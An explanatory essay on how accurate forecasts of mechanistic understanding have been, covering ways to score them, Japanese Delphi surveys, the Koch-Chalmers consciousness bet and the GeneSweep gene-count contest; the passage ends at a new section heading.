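# How accurate have forecasts of mechanistic understanding of complex systems been?

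## What a forecast of understanding claims, and how it can be scored

Scientists who study complex systems, such as brains, cells, diseases and more recently artificial neural networks, often predict when they will understand them. They make these forecasts in talks, interviews, surveys, bets and funding proposals. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can now check the forecasts. Their accuracy also matters outside these fields, because some plans for keeping advanced AI safe assume that researchers will, by a certain time, be able to explain what happens inside an AI system.

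Forecasts of understanding can be hard to check. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik recalls starting as an assistant professor working on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Colleagues were finding new components of it almost every week, and he feared they would discover everything before he had set up his laboratory. David Papermaster, whom he asked for advice, thought that a field eventually reaches a stage where models that looked complete fail, obvious predictions turn out wrong and most of the hoped-for wonder drugs don't work. Neither man gave a date or said what "everything" would consist of, so nobody can say how far off their forecasts were.

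### Mechanistic understanding

Philosophers of science have a fairly settled account of what biologists look for when they look for a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), arranged so that together they produce "regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. A complete description includes every step from start to finish. The paper calls a description with missing steps a "sketch", which shows where work remains. A later version of the definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as broadly adopted, drops the word "regular", so that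 a mechanism that runs only once can still count.

A description can fit a system very well without explaining it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted where the planets would appear, but nobody now thinks the circles are why planets move. Craver writes in *When mechanistic models explain* that someone who can explain a system, rather than only describe it, can also say what would happen if things were different and use that knowledge to control the system. Mechanistic understanding, then, means explaining what a system does in terms of its parts, their activities and how they are organised, well enough to predict the effect of changing a part.

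Craver's main case is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict its shape and speed. They insisted that the equations were an empirical description, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted just as well. They had no account of how the cell's membrane lets charged particles through. Biologists now know that proteins in the membrane open and close as channels, but this was still disputed between 1965 and 1973, when prominent scientists at meetings would ask anyone who said "channel" to first disown any claim about mechanism. A physiologist's promise in 1945 that science would "account for" the nerve impulse by 1955 would have been fulfilled three years early if it meant equations that predict the impulse, but more than a decade late if it meant the mechanism.

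Craver also warns that what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", can stand in for an activity that nobody has identified, and that people forget they are placeholders. Forecasts are full of such words. For example, a sufficiently generous judge could mark "We will know how the brain encodes memories" as correct at almost any time.

### Five things "understanding" can mean

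A forecaster who says "understand" may have any of these in mind:

1. A list of parts.
2. A wiring map, which shows what connects to what. (For a nervous system the map is a connectome.)
3. Prediction of what the system will do if left alone.
4. Control, the ability to make the system do something or stop doing it.
5. An explanation that survives interventions, meaning an account of how the parts produce the behaviour that stays right when somebody alters a part.

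Knowing a system's parts and wiring, and being able to predict its behavior, doesn't guarantee understanding how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, by studying it as though it were an animal's brain. Engineers had already photographed the chip and traced its 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. A simulator built from that map computes the voltage on each wire accurately enough to play *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording therefore started with the parts, the wiring and near-perfect prediction, which is more than any neuroscientist has for a brain.

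They then tried the standard methods of neuroscience, including removing transistors one at a time to see what broke. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. Such a transistor isn't specific to *Donkey Kong*; it does some small job that the game happens to need, perhaps as part of a circuit that adds numbers. Someone with these results could switch off *Donkey Kong* at will and still have a completely wrong idea of how the chip works.

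Each of the five can occur without the others. A tray of loose transistors gives you the parts without the wiring. Someone who has the wiring diagram but does not know what a transistor does cannot use it to predict anything. Brain mappers are in roughly this position because, as Jonas and Kording point out, a connectome does not include how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. A child who has played the game for a year can predict what the barrels will do without ever having seen a transistor, and one who has never played can still turn the machine off. An engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. She can also say what would go wrong if the adder failed. Yet she may never have seen the layout of the transistors, may have no way to open the chip, and could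 not say what will be on the screen in ten minutes without running the program.

The simulator also correctly predicts what happens when someone deletes a transistor, but having a copy of it doesn't seem to be enough to understand the chip. Its user learns nothing about why a deletion has the effect it does, and has to run the program again for the next one. This is why the definition above requires an explanation in terms of what the parts do as well as the predictions.

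Artificial neural networks put researchers in much the same position as Jonas and Kording. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its weights. Engineers write a short procedure that adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its task well; no one picks the values by hand or needs to know what any of them is for. Interpretability is research that explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that a practitioner could define an object-recognising network in under 100 lines of code and inspect every weight, yet nobody they knew could say how it told a cat from a dog. They thought it possible that no explanation short enough for a person to follow exists. Because a network is a file on a computer, researchers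 already have its parts list, its wiring map and an exact working copy. A forecast about interpretability therefore has to be about explanation, or about the control that explanation would allow, and these took longest to achieve for the nerve impulse.

### The score sheet

Forecasts from different fields can be compared once the same seven facts are recorded for each: who made the forecast, when they made it, exactly what they predicted, the date they named, their stated confidence, what happened, and the delay ratio. The exact prediction needs the most care, because a wiring map can be mistaken for an explanation.

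The delay ratio is the time from a forecast to the actual result, divided by the forecast horizon, which is the time from the forecast to the date it names. If a biologist in 1980 promises a result by 1990 and it arrives in 2010, the horizon is 10 years, the wait is 30, and the ratio is 3. A result that arrives on time scores 1, and an early one scores less than 1. Henry Markram's forecast about simulating a human brain, made in 2009 for 2019, is still unmet in 2026. It is an open case, meaning that its date has passed without the result, and after 17 years with a horizon of 10, its ratio is at least 1.7.

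Open cases are hard to average, but leaving them out makes forecasters look more accurate, because only the cases where the result arrived remain. Recent forecasts can also look better than they are. One made in 2016 for 2021 cannot show a ratio above 2 in 2026, however wrong it eventually proves. The ratio also penalizes short horizons more heavily. A result that comes five years late gives a ratio of 6 if it was promised in one year and 1.1 if it was promised in fifty, so it makes sense to look at how many years late a result is as well as the ratio.

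Some forecasts can't be scored with this measure because they give no specific horizon to divide by. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley were right when they wrote in 1952 that "Details of the mechanism will probably not be settled for some time" (quoted by Craver), but they didn't say how long.

For stated confidence the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that failed to happen scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Another who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Had it happened, the first would have scored 0.01 and the second 0.25 again. Because of the squaring, confident mistakes cost a great deal, but there is no reward for false modesty either. If the real chance of an event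 is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the score to expect on average is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

A single Brier score is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, since someone who is right to be 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. The score is also the same whether a forecast misses its deadline by a month or by thirty years, so we report the delay ratio beside it. Many scientists say only that something "will" happen. It is fairer to leave the score blank for these forecasts than to read "will" as 100%, which would attribute to the scientists a probability they never gave and score every failure as 1, the worst possible.

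### Who decides when something is understood?

These scores all depend on whether the forecast came true, which is often a matter of opinion when the forecast is about understanding. Neuroscientists disagree about what it would mean to understand the brain. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), twelve of them discuss whether it will happen and how anyone would know. Ehud Ahissar's answer is headed "Eventually!" but begins "It will take forever." Botond Roska thinks we will never know when we have understood the brain. Dileep George would want machines that generalise as flexibly as people do and that match the brain's circuits in detail. Arjun Bharioke would accept being able to look at a group of neurons and make a good guess about what each will do, a standard close to the mechanistic one.

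Some of the proposed tests conflict, rather than just differing in strictness. *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022) collects the views of nine neuroscientists. Joe Paton's litmus test is whether we can build a brain, though not necessarily an exact replica. Zahid Padamsey says that if a supercomputer simulated every atom of a brain and correctly predicted its behaviour, we still "wouldn't understand anything", because understanding means predicting with few parameters. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that we will understand the brain by 2045, and in 2045 a computer runs a simulated brain that behaves like a person. A judge who accepts building a brain as the test records a success, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.01. A judge who follows Padamsey may well record a failure, which gives it a score of 0.81.

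One way to make a forecast of understanding easier to score is to ask what the understanding is for. Emily Murphy, one of the twelve, observes that we already understand the brain stem well enough to define death. Ben Hayden told Cashin-Garbutt that if a treatment makes addiction or depression 2% less of a burden for 10% of the population, it hardly matters whether anyone understands the brain. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Mark Humphries argues that full understanding requires that there be a finite amount to know, that we can get at it, and that we can grasp it once we have it. If each condition has a 79% chance of being met, the chance of all three is under half. (The figures are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes the conditions are independent.) But he concedes that good prediction might be enough to repair a brain that has gone wrong. Standards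 like these are much easier to score, but they measure prediction and control, so meeting one doesn't show that anybody understands the mechanism.

There may be no clear moment at which understanding arrives. Yarkoni (2018), in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, calculates that a thousandfold growth in knowledge over 200 years requires only 3.5% growth a year, which seems modest. But nothing will signal that we have got there, because no single person could hold all that knowledge in their head. Yarkoni's example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people are left to their own thoughts. Most researchers who study it would say that we do not know what it does. Yarkoni thinks that we either know already (it supports the sort of thinking people do at rest) or never will, because the network is a by-product of how researchers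 measure the brain and has no single function to find. A forecast that science would discover its function by 2018 could therefore be scored as correct, incorrect or badly posed.

Standards for understanding also change after a forecast is made. Machamer and colleagues note that researchers in each field stop looking for further mechanisms at some level, and that this level can change. Anne Churchland told Cashin-Garbutt, for example, that once you know which brain areas take part in a decision, you start to ask how the neurons came to be that way. A judge today may therefore reject a forecast that its author's contemporaries would have accepted. A judge can just as easily be too lenient, by accepting a team's claim of success when it promised an explanation but delivered only a list of parts.

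These forecasts can still be scored, but the judge has to explain their reasoning. If forecasters named something that anyone could observe, the judge should score them on that, even if it now looks like a low bar. If they said only "understand" or "explain", the mechanistic definition is a reasonable default, and the judge should give a second verdict if a weaker reading would change the result. Graders who want a single answer tend to use a middle category, as the Japanese assessors of old technology forecasts do with "partially realized". Readers then have to find out whether the missing part was a few details or the explanation itself.

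## Expert surveys that were checked decades later

Since 1971 the Japanese government has asked experts, roughly every five years, when particular advances in science and technology will arrive. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and panels of specialists have checked what happened. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, notes that no other country has run such surveys without a break. Yoshiko Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992. Most of the topics are technologies, such as solar cells and traffic control systems, but a few are about when scientists will be able to explain something, such as how neurons give rise to thought or why we age.

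### How the surveys work

These are Delphi surveys, in which the same experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see the whole group's first answers before answering again. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method, and Gordon and Helmer used it there to forecast up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They wanted to gather expert judgement without a committee, where people follow the majority or cling to opinions they have already stated in public. Eighty-two people on six panels took part, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. For each possible breakthrough, the experts assigned probabilities to a series of future periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance of having happened. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of these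 years was 1975, and the middle half of the experts fell between 1972 and 1988.

The answers could change a lot from one round to the next. The panel's first median forecast for drugs that control personality was 2050. Gordon and Helmer then rewrote the item to specify widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs with specific psychological effects, and the median moved to 2000. They could not tell whether the new wording caused the change, because the panel's membership had changed too.

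The Japanese surveys usually have two rounds. Panels of specialists write the topics, each describing something that might happen in the next thirty years or so. The first survey had 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses; the fifth had 1,149 topics and drew 2,385. The twelfth has about 836 topics and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's call for respondents (2024). NISTEP uses the median answer for each topic as the forecast year. In the ninth survey, a topic in basic science counted as realized once scientists had made the principle or phenomenon clear. The report on that survey, NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010), contains the main check on the old forecasts.

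### What the panels found

Twelve panels graded the topics of the first five surveys as fully realized, partially realized or not realized by the end of 2009. NISTEP allowed a grade of "partially realized" when only some of the things a topic named had happened, when researchers had achieved only part of what it required, or when its wording was so vague that the topic could be judged either realized or not.

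The five surveys contain 4,320 topics, an average of 360 for each panel of a leader and about ten members. The panels considered the old topics at a meeting in January 2010, where they also had to discuss the new survey's interim results. If assessors in 2004 had graded a topic as realized, the panels kept that grade, so a topic could move up to "realized" but never down from it.

NISTEP found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part, and the figure hardly varies between surveys. Most of these topics were only partially realized. Of the 4,052 topics that NISTEP counted, the panels graded 864 (21%) as fully realized, 1,984 (49%) as partially realized and 1,204 (30%) as not realized.

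The published rates don't measure whether the forecasts were on time, so we can't calculate a delay ratio from them. NISTEP did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones because, as Yokoo explains, it is sometimes hard to say exactly when something was realized. A topic from 1971 with a forecast date of 1980 counts as a success whether it was realized in 1979 or 2009.

Topics in the first survey also had much longer to come true than those in the fifth. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* avoids this problem by comparing the grades each survey received about twenty years after it took place. The table combines the study's figures with NISTEP's.

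| Survey | Topics | Fully realized after about 20 years | Fully realized by end of 2009 | Fully or partially realized by end of 2009 | Topics asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 35% | 72% | 1% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 29% | 69% | 2% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 25% | 74% | 2% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 17% | 69% | 4% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 10% | 69% | 6% |

At the twenty-year mark, the share of fully realized topics fell from 28% to 10%. By the Institute's count, another 58% of the fifth survey's topics were partially realized and 32% not at all. Oddly, the share of the second survey's topics that assessors graded as not realized rose from 16% in 1994 to 31% by 2009. Some of those topics may have come due between those years, or the later panels may have been stricter.

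The topics became harder in later surveys, so the fall doesn't show that experts became worse at forecasting. Nearly a quarter of the first survey's topics had near-term dates, compared with 1.7% of the fifth's, and near-term forecasts come true much more often. In the first three surveys, according to NISTEP, more than 80% of the topics forecast for the next 15 years came true at least in part. The share was about 70% for topics forecast 16 to 20 years ahead, about 50% for 21 to 25 years, and a little over 30% for 25 to 30 years. The later surveys also had more topics about technologies coming into widespread use, which NISTEP says are hard to judge and often get the middle grade.

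NISTEP's counting method also makes the record look slightly better than it was, because it left out topics whose forecast date had not yet arrived unless they had already happened. In the fifth survey, it dropped 154 such topics that had not happened and kept 73 that had. Counting only the 922 topics due by the end of 2009 lowers the share realized at least in part from 69% to 67%. The drop is larger in life science, where the experts had forecast nearly half of the topics for after 2009. There the share falls from 87% to roughly 80%.

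A later check used a better procedure and found much the same percentage. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Its assessors looked for evidence, such as press releases and news reports, and consulted a network of experts on doubtful cases before specialists settled the final grades. They found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. However, "partially realized" still included topics with unclear definitions that seemed to have happened to some extent. The Institute also included only those fifth-survey topics that the panels had graded as not realized, so it did not recheck the 596 that had received the middle grade in 2009.

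### Topics that ask for an explanation

The Institute sorted the topics by whether they concerned elucidation, development, practical use or widespread use. The elucidation topics are the closest the surveys come to forecasts of mechanistic understanding. They made up only 1% of the topics in the first survey, rising to 6% (about 70 topics) in the fifth. Neither the Institute's studies nor NISTEP's 2010 report gives a separate realization rate for them.

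Results by field give a rough idea of forecast accuracy. In the fifth survey, the panels graded 34% of communications topics as fully realized, but only 7% in life science and 2% in health and medicine. They gave 80% of the life science topics the middle grade. Biologists had evidently made progress on most of these topics but had seldom achieved everything the topic described.

Yokoo is more encouraged by the life science results. In 1992 the experts expected 46 life science topics to be realized after 2009, but by the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them had already been at least partially realized. Yokoo therefore warns against assuming that such advances must take a long time. Across all fields, 73 topics were at least partially realized earlier than expected, but only five of them were fully realized. Two of the five were in life science. One was growing a whole animal from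 embryonic stem cells alone, and the other was determining the complete sequence of human DNA. Neither is an explanation of how a biological system works, and the topics on the mechanism of ageing and on how cells turn cancerous were only partially realized.

Together, NISTEP and Yokoo report grades for five 1992 topics about identifying a mechanism, all "partially realized". The table gives two delay ratios for each topic. The first counts partial realization as success, and is a maximum because the panels recorded only that it had happened by 2009, not when. The second requires full realization and treats the topic as still open in 2026.

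| What scientists would explain | Forecast year | Ratio if "partially" counts | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cells turn cancerous, for almost all types of cancer | 2010 | at most 0.9 | at least 1.9 |
| The mechanism of ageing | 2013 | at most 0.8 | at least 1.6 |
| The neural basis of emotion | 2017 | at most 0.7 | at least 1.4 |
| The link between thought and the activity of neurons | 2018 | at most 0.7 | at least 1.3 |
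| The mechanism of individual ageing, with a therapy based on it | 2018 | at most 0.7 | at least 1.3 |

All five forecasts were early on one reading and late on the other. They can't substitute for the missing rate, because both lists contain only topics that arrived before their forecast dates and would leave out any elucidation topic that the panels graded as not realized.

### Thought and emotion

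The experts surveyed in 1992 expected scientists to clarify "the link between the thought process and the neuron activities inside the brain" by 2018 and the neurobiological basis of human emotion by 2017. In 2009 the panels graded both as partially realized, and Yokoo lists them among the topics that came true more than five years early. The published tables do not list the discoveries on which the panels based these grades.

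The grade of "partially realized" is defensible under NISTEP's own rules, since both topics are loose enough to read either way. A panel could have pointed to brain scans showing which regions become more active during a task, or to recordings from single neurons. But it could have cited similar evidence in 1992. By then physiologists had recorded monkey neurons whose firing tracked the animal's judgement of which way a pattern of dots was moving, and had shown that damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, disrupts learned fear in rats. If findings like these are enough for the grade, both topics qualified before anyone filled in the questionnaire. The experts who answered 2017 and 2018 must have expected more.

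They may have expected a mechanism, an account of how particular neurons produce a thought or feeling. Nobody had such an account in 2009, and neuroscientists still disagree about what would count as one. It also isn't clear how closely anyone looked, since none of the twelve panels specialized in neuroscience.

The grade is therefore credible evidence that research had made some progress, but not that the forecasts came true. If the forecasts are read as predicting mechanistic explanations, neither has been fulfilled yet, and the delay ratios are at least 1.4 for emotion and 1.3 for thought. Those minimums are low mainly because the forecast horizons were so long. If scientists explained both tomorrow, forecasts made 25 years ahead would have been off by only about nine years, a respectable result. If the explanations take until 2060, the ratios will be about 2.7 and 2.6.

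### Cancer: the mechanism and the treatment

Several of the surveys also asked when doctors would be able to prevent metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body. This is a forecast of control, which is much easier to check. In 1977 the median answer was 1993. The next three surveys each placed the topic in two fields, giving two dates: 1999 and 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug that prevents metastasis by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. In the 33 years since 1977, the expected date had slipped by 30 years. Yokoo (2010) observes in the Japanese original of the article that prevention was always about 15 to 20 years away. By the end of 2009, the 1977 forecast already had a delay ratio of at least 2.

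Yokoo wrote that the mechanism by which cancer cells become malignant was "steadily becoming clear", although nobody had developed a way to prevent metastasis. The 1992 survey had topics on both, with forecast dates close together. The panels graded the first as partially realized and the second as not realized, for technical reasons.

One explanation is that scientists can understand a process without being able to control it. Even when biologists know which step to block, chemists may have no safe drug that blocks it. A cell turning cancerous is also a different process from a cancer spreading. But the grading probably accounts for some of the gap too. Patients still developed metastases, so a panel could hardly call that problem partly solved. A panel grading a forecast about a mechanism can always point to some findings, so it will rarely write "not realized". If so, forecasts of explanation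 will tend to look more successful than forecasts of control even when the science has advanced no further.

### What a median year hides

A median forecast does not show what the dissenting experts expected. In the first survey, in 1971, the median forecast for reproducing laboratory animals from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, was 2000. The sixth survey asked when cloning livestock in this way would become practical, and the median answer was 2015. In February 1997, shortly after the experts had replied, researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo uses the case to show that a minority can foresee a breakthrough without this appearing in the result. The Japanese version adds that we should conclude from the first survey's median only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

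On that reading, a median is close to a 50% forecast, which gets the same Brier score whether or not it comes true, so we can't use the score to tell good panels from bad ones. To check whether about half of the topics came true by their median year, we would need dates that NISTEP did not record. Medians from more recent surveys, such as those of AI researchers in 2023 and neuroscientists in 2025, need the same caution.

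The second round makes the experts look more united than they are, so someone who sees only the final results could easily mistake some deference to the majority for evidence. In the Science and Technology Agency's summary of the second survey (1977), the officials then in charge explain that opinions converge because people who are unsure of their answers can be expected to side with the majority. Gordon and Helmer had hoped that anonymous questionnaires would reduce this effect. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that asking again moved the median for only about 20% of topics, typically to a date two or three years later, but narrowed the spread of answers for about half.

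Many respondents were not specialists in the topics they were asked about. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) examined the fifth survey, whose respondents included people with less expertise, and concluded that groups of experts only would give more reliable forecasts. Respondents' expertise was still mixed in 2009. A sample questionnaire in NISTEP's report shows the first-round answers to eight computing topics, and on each topic 42% to 59% of respondents rated their own knowledge as low. NISTEP defined "low" as having read specialist literature on the subject or heard experts talk about it.

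The 70% also depends on which topics the panels chose. They look for topics that seem important and usually feasible within thirty years. NISTEP found that topics rated highly important came true more often, and thinks this is because they had received priority. Other choices lower the rate. Panels sometimes include deliberately ambitious topics, or rival technologies that can't both succeed. They also repeat topics, so one unsolved problem can count as several failures. Preventing metastasis, for example, appears seven times in the first five surveys, once in 1977 and twice in each of the next three.

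Elucidation topics have almost no influence on the overall rate. They make up 1% to 6% of each survey, or about 150 of the 4,320 topics. If the panels had graded all of them as failures, the overall rate would have fallen by three or four percentage points at most.

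## Bets and dated predictions by individual scientists

A scientist who bets on a forecast has to answer for it if it is wrong, unlike the members of a Delphi panel, who don't have to answer for the panel's median. A bet has terms, a date and an opponent who will object if the loser tries to redefine success. Giles's *Scientific wagers* (2002) quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of a website for long-term bets, who thinks people make irresponsible predictions because they normally lose nothing by being wrong.

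Someone who bets at equal stakes, such as a case of wine against a case of wine, and wants to win should think their side has at least a 50% chance of being right. If they lose, their Brier score is 0.25 or worse.

There are few such bets about understanding, and the people who make them are unusual. A bet needs two people who disagree, so bets tend to attract people with stronger views than their colleagues, and some bettors want publicity. The argument can also continue after the loser pays. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive by 1990. Ehrlich lost and paid, but told Giles that the bet showed only that they had picked poor indicators of how fast people use up natural resources.

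### Koch, Chalmers and the neural correlates of consciousness

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Christof Koch began working on consciousness with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. They looked for its neural correlates, the smallest physical signature in the brain sufficient for a particular experience, such as seeing red, and set aside the question of why brain activity produces experience at all. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), a set of experiments in 1996 so excited Crick that he announced scientists would find the correlates by the end of the century.

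In June 1998, after a day at a conference in Bremen and a few drinks, Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find a signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Chalmers also expected scientists to find one, but not that soon.

Both men then forgot the exact terms. The journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet, and he eventually found the cassette of the interview and described it in New Scientist (2018). On the tape, Chalmers says the signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", probably fewer than ten. An intrinsic property is a property of the neuron itself, such as its pattern of firing.

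Koch could have won the bet without anyone explaining consciousness. Chalmers told Snaprud that finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation, and he expected a full theory to take another 100 or 200 years. Of the five meanings of "understanding", a list of parts is the closest to what the bet required.

By the time Snaprud found the tape, Koch favoured a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, and suggested that the connections between its neurons could count as the intrinsic properties. Chalmers objected that these were properties of a network, and questioned whether a whole zone was a small set of neurons. Koch admitted that a "magical" property inside particular neurons was unlikely. Without an opponent and a tape, Koch could have adjusted the forecast to fit the newer theory, and few people would have noticed.

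### The Cogitate experiments

Researchers had plenty of data by then, but it had ruled out few theories. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 published experiments on consciousness. Quanta Magazine reports that Yaron could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation tried to fix this by funding adversarial collaborations, in which rival theorists agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each result would mean. The first tested two theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and it gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters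 think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the cortex.

The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiment in laboratories that favoured neither theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had MRI scans, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted in the brain. All of them viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each while watching for particular targets. The pictures were easy to see, so a theorist could not blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

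The researchers had registered three main predictions in advance.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Passed: activity at the back of the cortex revealed both the category of a picture and which way it faced | Mixed: prefrontal activity revealed the category, but little or nothing about which way a face was turned |
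| How does activity change while the picture stays on screen? | Passed: some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, though information about orientation faded | Failed: prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but the predicted second burst when it vanished was missing |
| Which areas synchronize? | Failed: synchrony at the back of the cortex was brief instead of sustained | Failed on the agreed measure, though a second, exploratory measure found the predicted link |

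The missing second burst is harder to excuse than the missing synchrony. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. The absence of the synchrony predicted by integrated information theory could partly reflect thin coverage, since only 12 electrodes in that analysis were in the relevant early visual areas.

Supporters of both theories offered explanations for the unfavourable results. Melanie Boly, who favours integrated information theory, pointed to the limited sampling. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the pictures vanished. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds and seem to become much cleverer when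 they have to explain away a bad result.

### Koch concedes

Ferrante and colleagues state that they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to discover the neural correlates, so the experiment was not meant to decide the bet. But its first results came out at a meeting in New York in June 2023, just as the 25 years ended. In WYSO's *A 25 year-old bet on human consciousness gets settled* (2023), Koch explains that he conceded because not everyone agreed on the correlates.

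Agreement among researchers is a different standard from the one recorded on the tape. Koch lost by both standards, so the difference did not affect the outcome. But if integrated information theory had passed every test, Koch might have claimed victory, and Chalmers might have objected that a network in the back of the cortex is not a small set of special neurons.

Koch's Brier score is at least 0.25 if he took the odds seriously, but he may not have. The New York Times (2023) reports that on stage he attributed the bet to drinks and enthusiasm and said, "When you're young, you've got to believe things will be simple". He gave Chalmers the wine and offered him double or nothing on finding the correlates by 2048, which Chalmers accepted. Koch is also one of the scientists behind *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons,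 McBride and colleagues, 2026), a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. If someone finds the correlates in 2048, Koch will win the second bet, and his first forecast will have a delay ratio of 2.

### GeneSweep

In May 2000, when the Human Genome Project was close to a draft sequence, the bioinformatician Ewan Birney asked scientists at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York to bet on the number of genes in the human genome. According to Choi's *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* (2003), only genes that code for proteins counted, and the closest guess would win. A bet cost $1 in 2000, $5 in 2001 and $20 after that, presumably because later bettors would know more.

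More than 460 people had bet by April 2003, and some guessed over 200,000, according to Ledbetter and Utz's history, *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*. Averages are available only for smaller tallies. The first 228 bets averaged 62,598, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gene Scientists bet on size of Human Genome*. Choi's tally, published in April 2003, has just 165 bets, ranging from 27,462 to 153,478. Two of the three winners guessed below that minimum, so the tally must be incomplete unless they bet in the last few weeks. Still, its average of 61,170 is close to that of the first 228 bets.

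Birney closed the contest in 2003 with a count of 24,847 genes. Lee Rowen, who sequenced genes at the Institute for Systems Biology, won with a guess of 25,947. Two runners-up had guessed 26,500 and 27,462, so all three guesses were too high. The Progress Educational Trust reported that only a handful of entrants had guessed below 30,000. The average guess in Choi's tally was about two and a half times the 2003 count and about three times the current estimate of roughly 20,000.

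Better evidence was available when the betting began. At the same meeting, Hugues Roest-Crollius presented an estimate of between about 27,000 and a little over 30,000 genes. His group had counted the stretches of DNA that matched between the pufferfish and human genomes, then divided by the number of matches in a typical known gene. Birney remembers thinking, "This guy's mad!", and bet 49,551. *The Gene Guessing Game*, also from 2000, extrapolated from the genes found on two finished chromosomes to estimate 30,500 to 39,000. Most of the bets date from that year, and most bettors evidently gave such estimates little weight.

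They had grown used to a figure of about 100,000 and had a theory that supported a high number. Biologists knew that a millimetre-long roundworm had nearly 20,000 genes, and Birney recalls people thinking that a human must need many more. Humans need about the same number. A single gene can produce several proteins, depending on which pieces of it the cell joins together, and cells also differ in when and where they use each gene.

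GeneSweep is weak evidence about how long explanations take, because nobody bet on a date. It is better evidence of what experts knew about the system they hoped to explain. They were wrong by a factor of two or three about the number of human genes, which should have been the easy part, because they misjudged how an organism gets its complexity. Averaging several hundred guesses didn't help, because so many of the bettors had made the same mistake. The field soon corrected the error. The first two papers on the human sequence, in 2001, reported about 31,000 and 26,588 protein-coding genes.

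Even so, the gene list is unfinished. Salzberg (2018), in *Open questions*, compared four catalogues, which listed between 19,901 and 21,306 protein-coding genes. They also listed thousands of genes whose product is RNA, which the contest had excluded. Biologists still have trouble defining exactly what counts as a gene.

### Wolpert, Sheldrake and the organism in the egg

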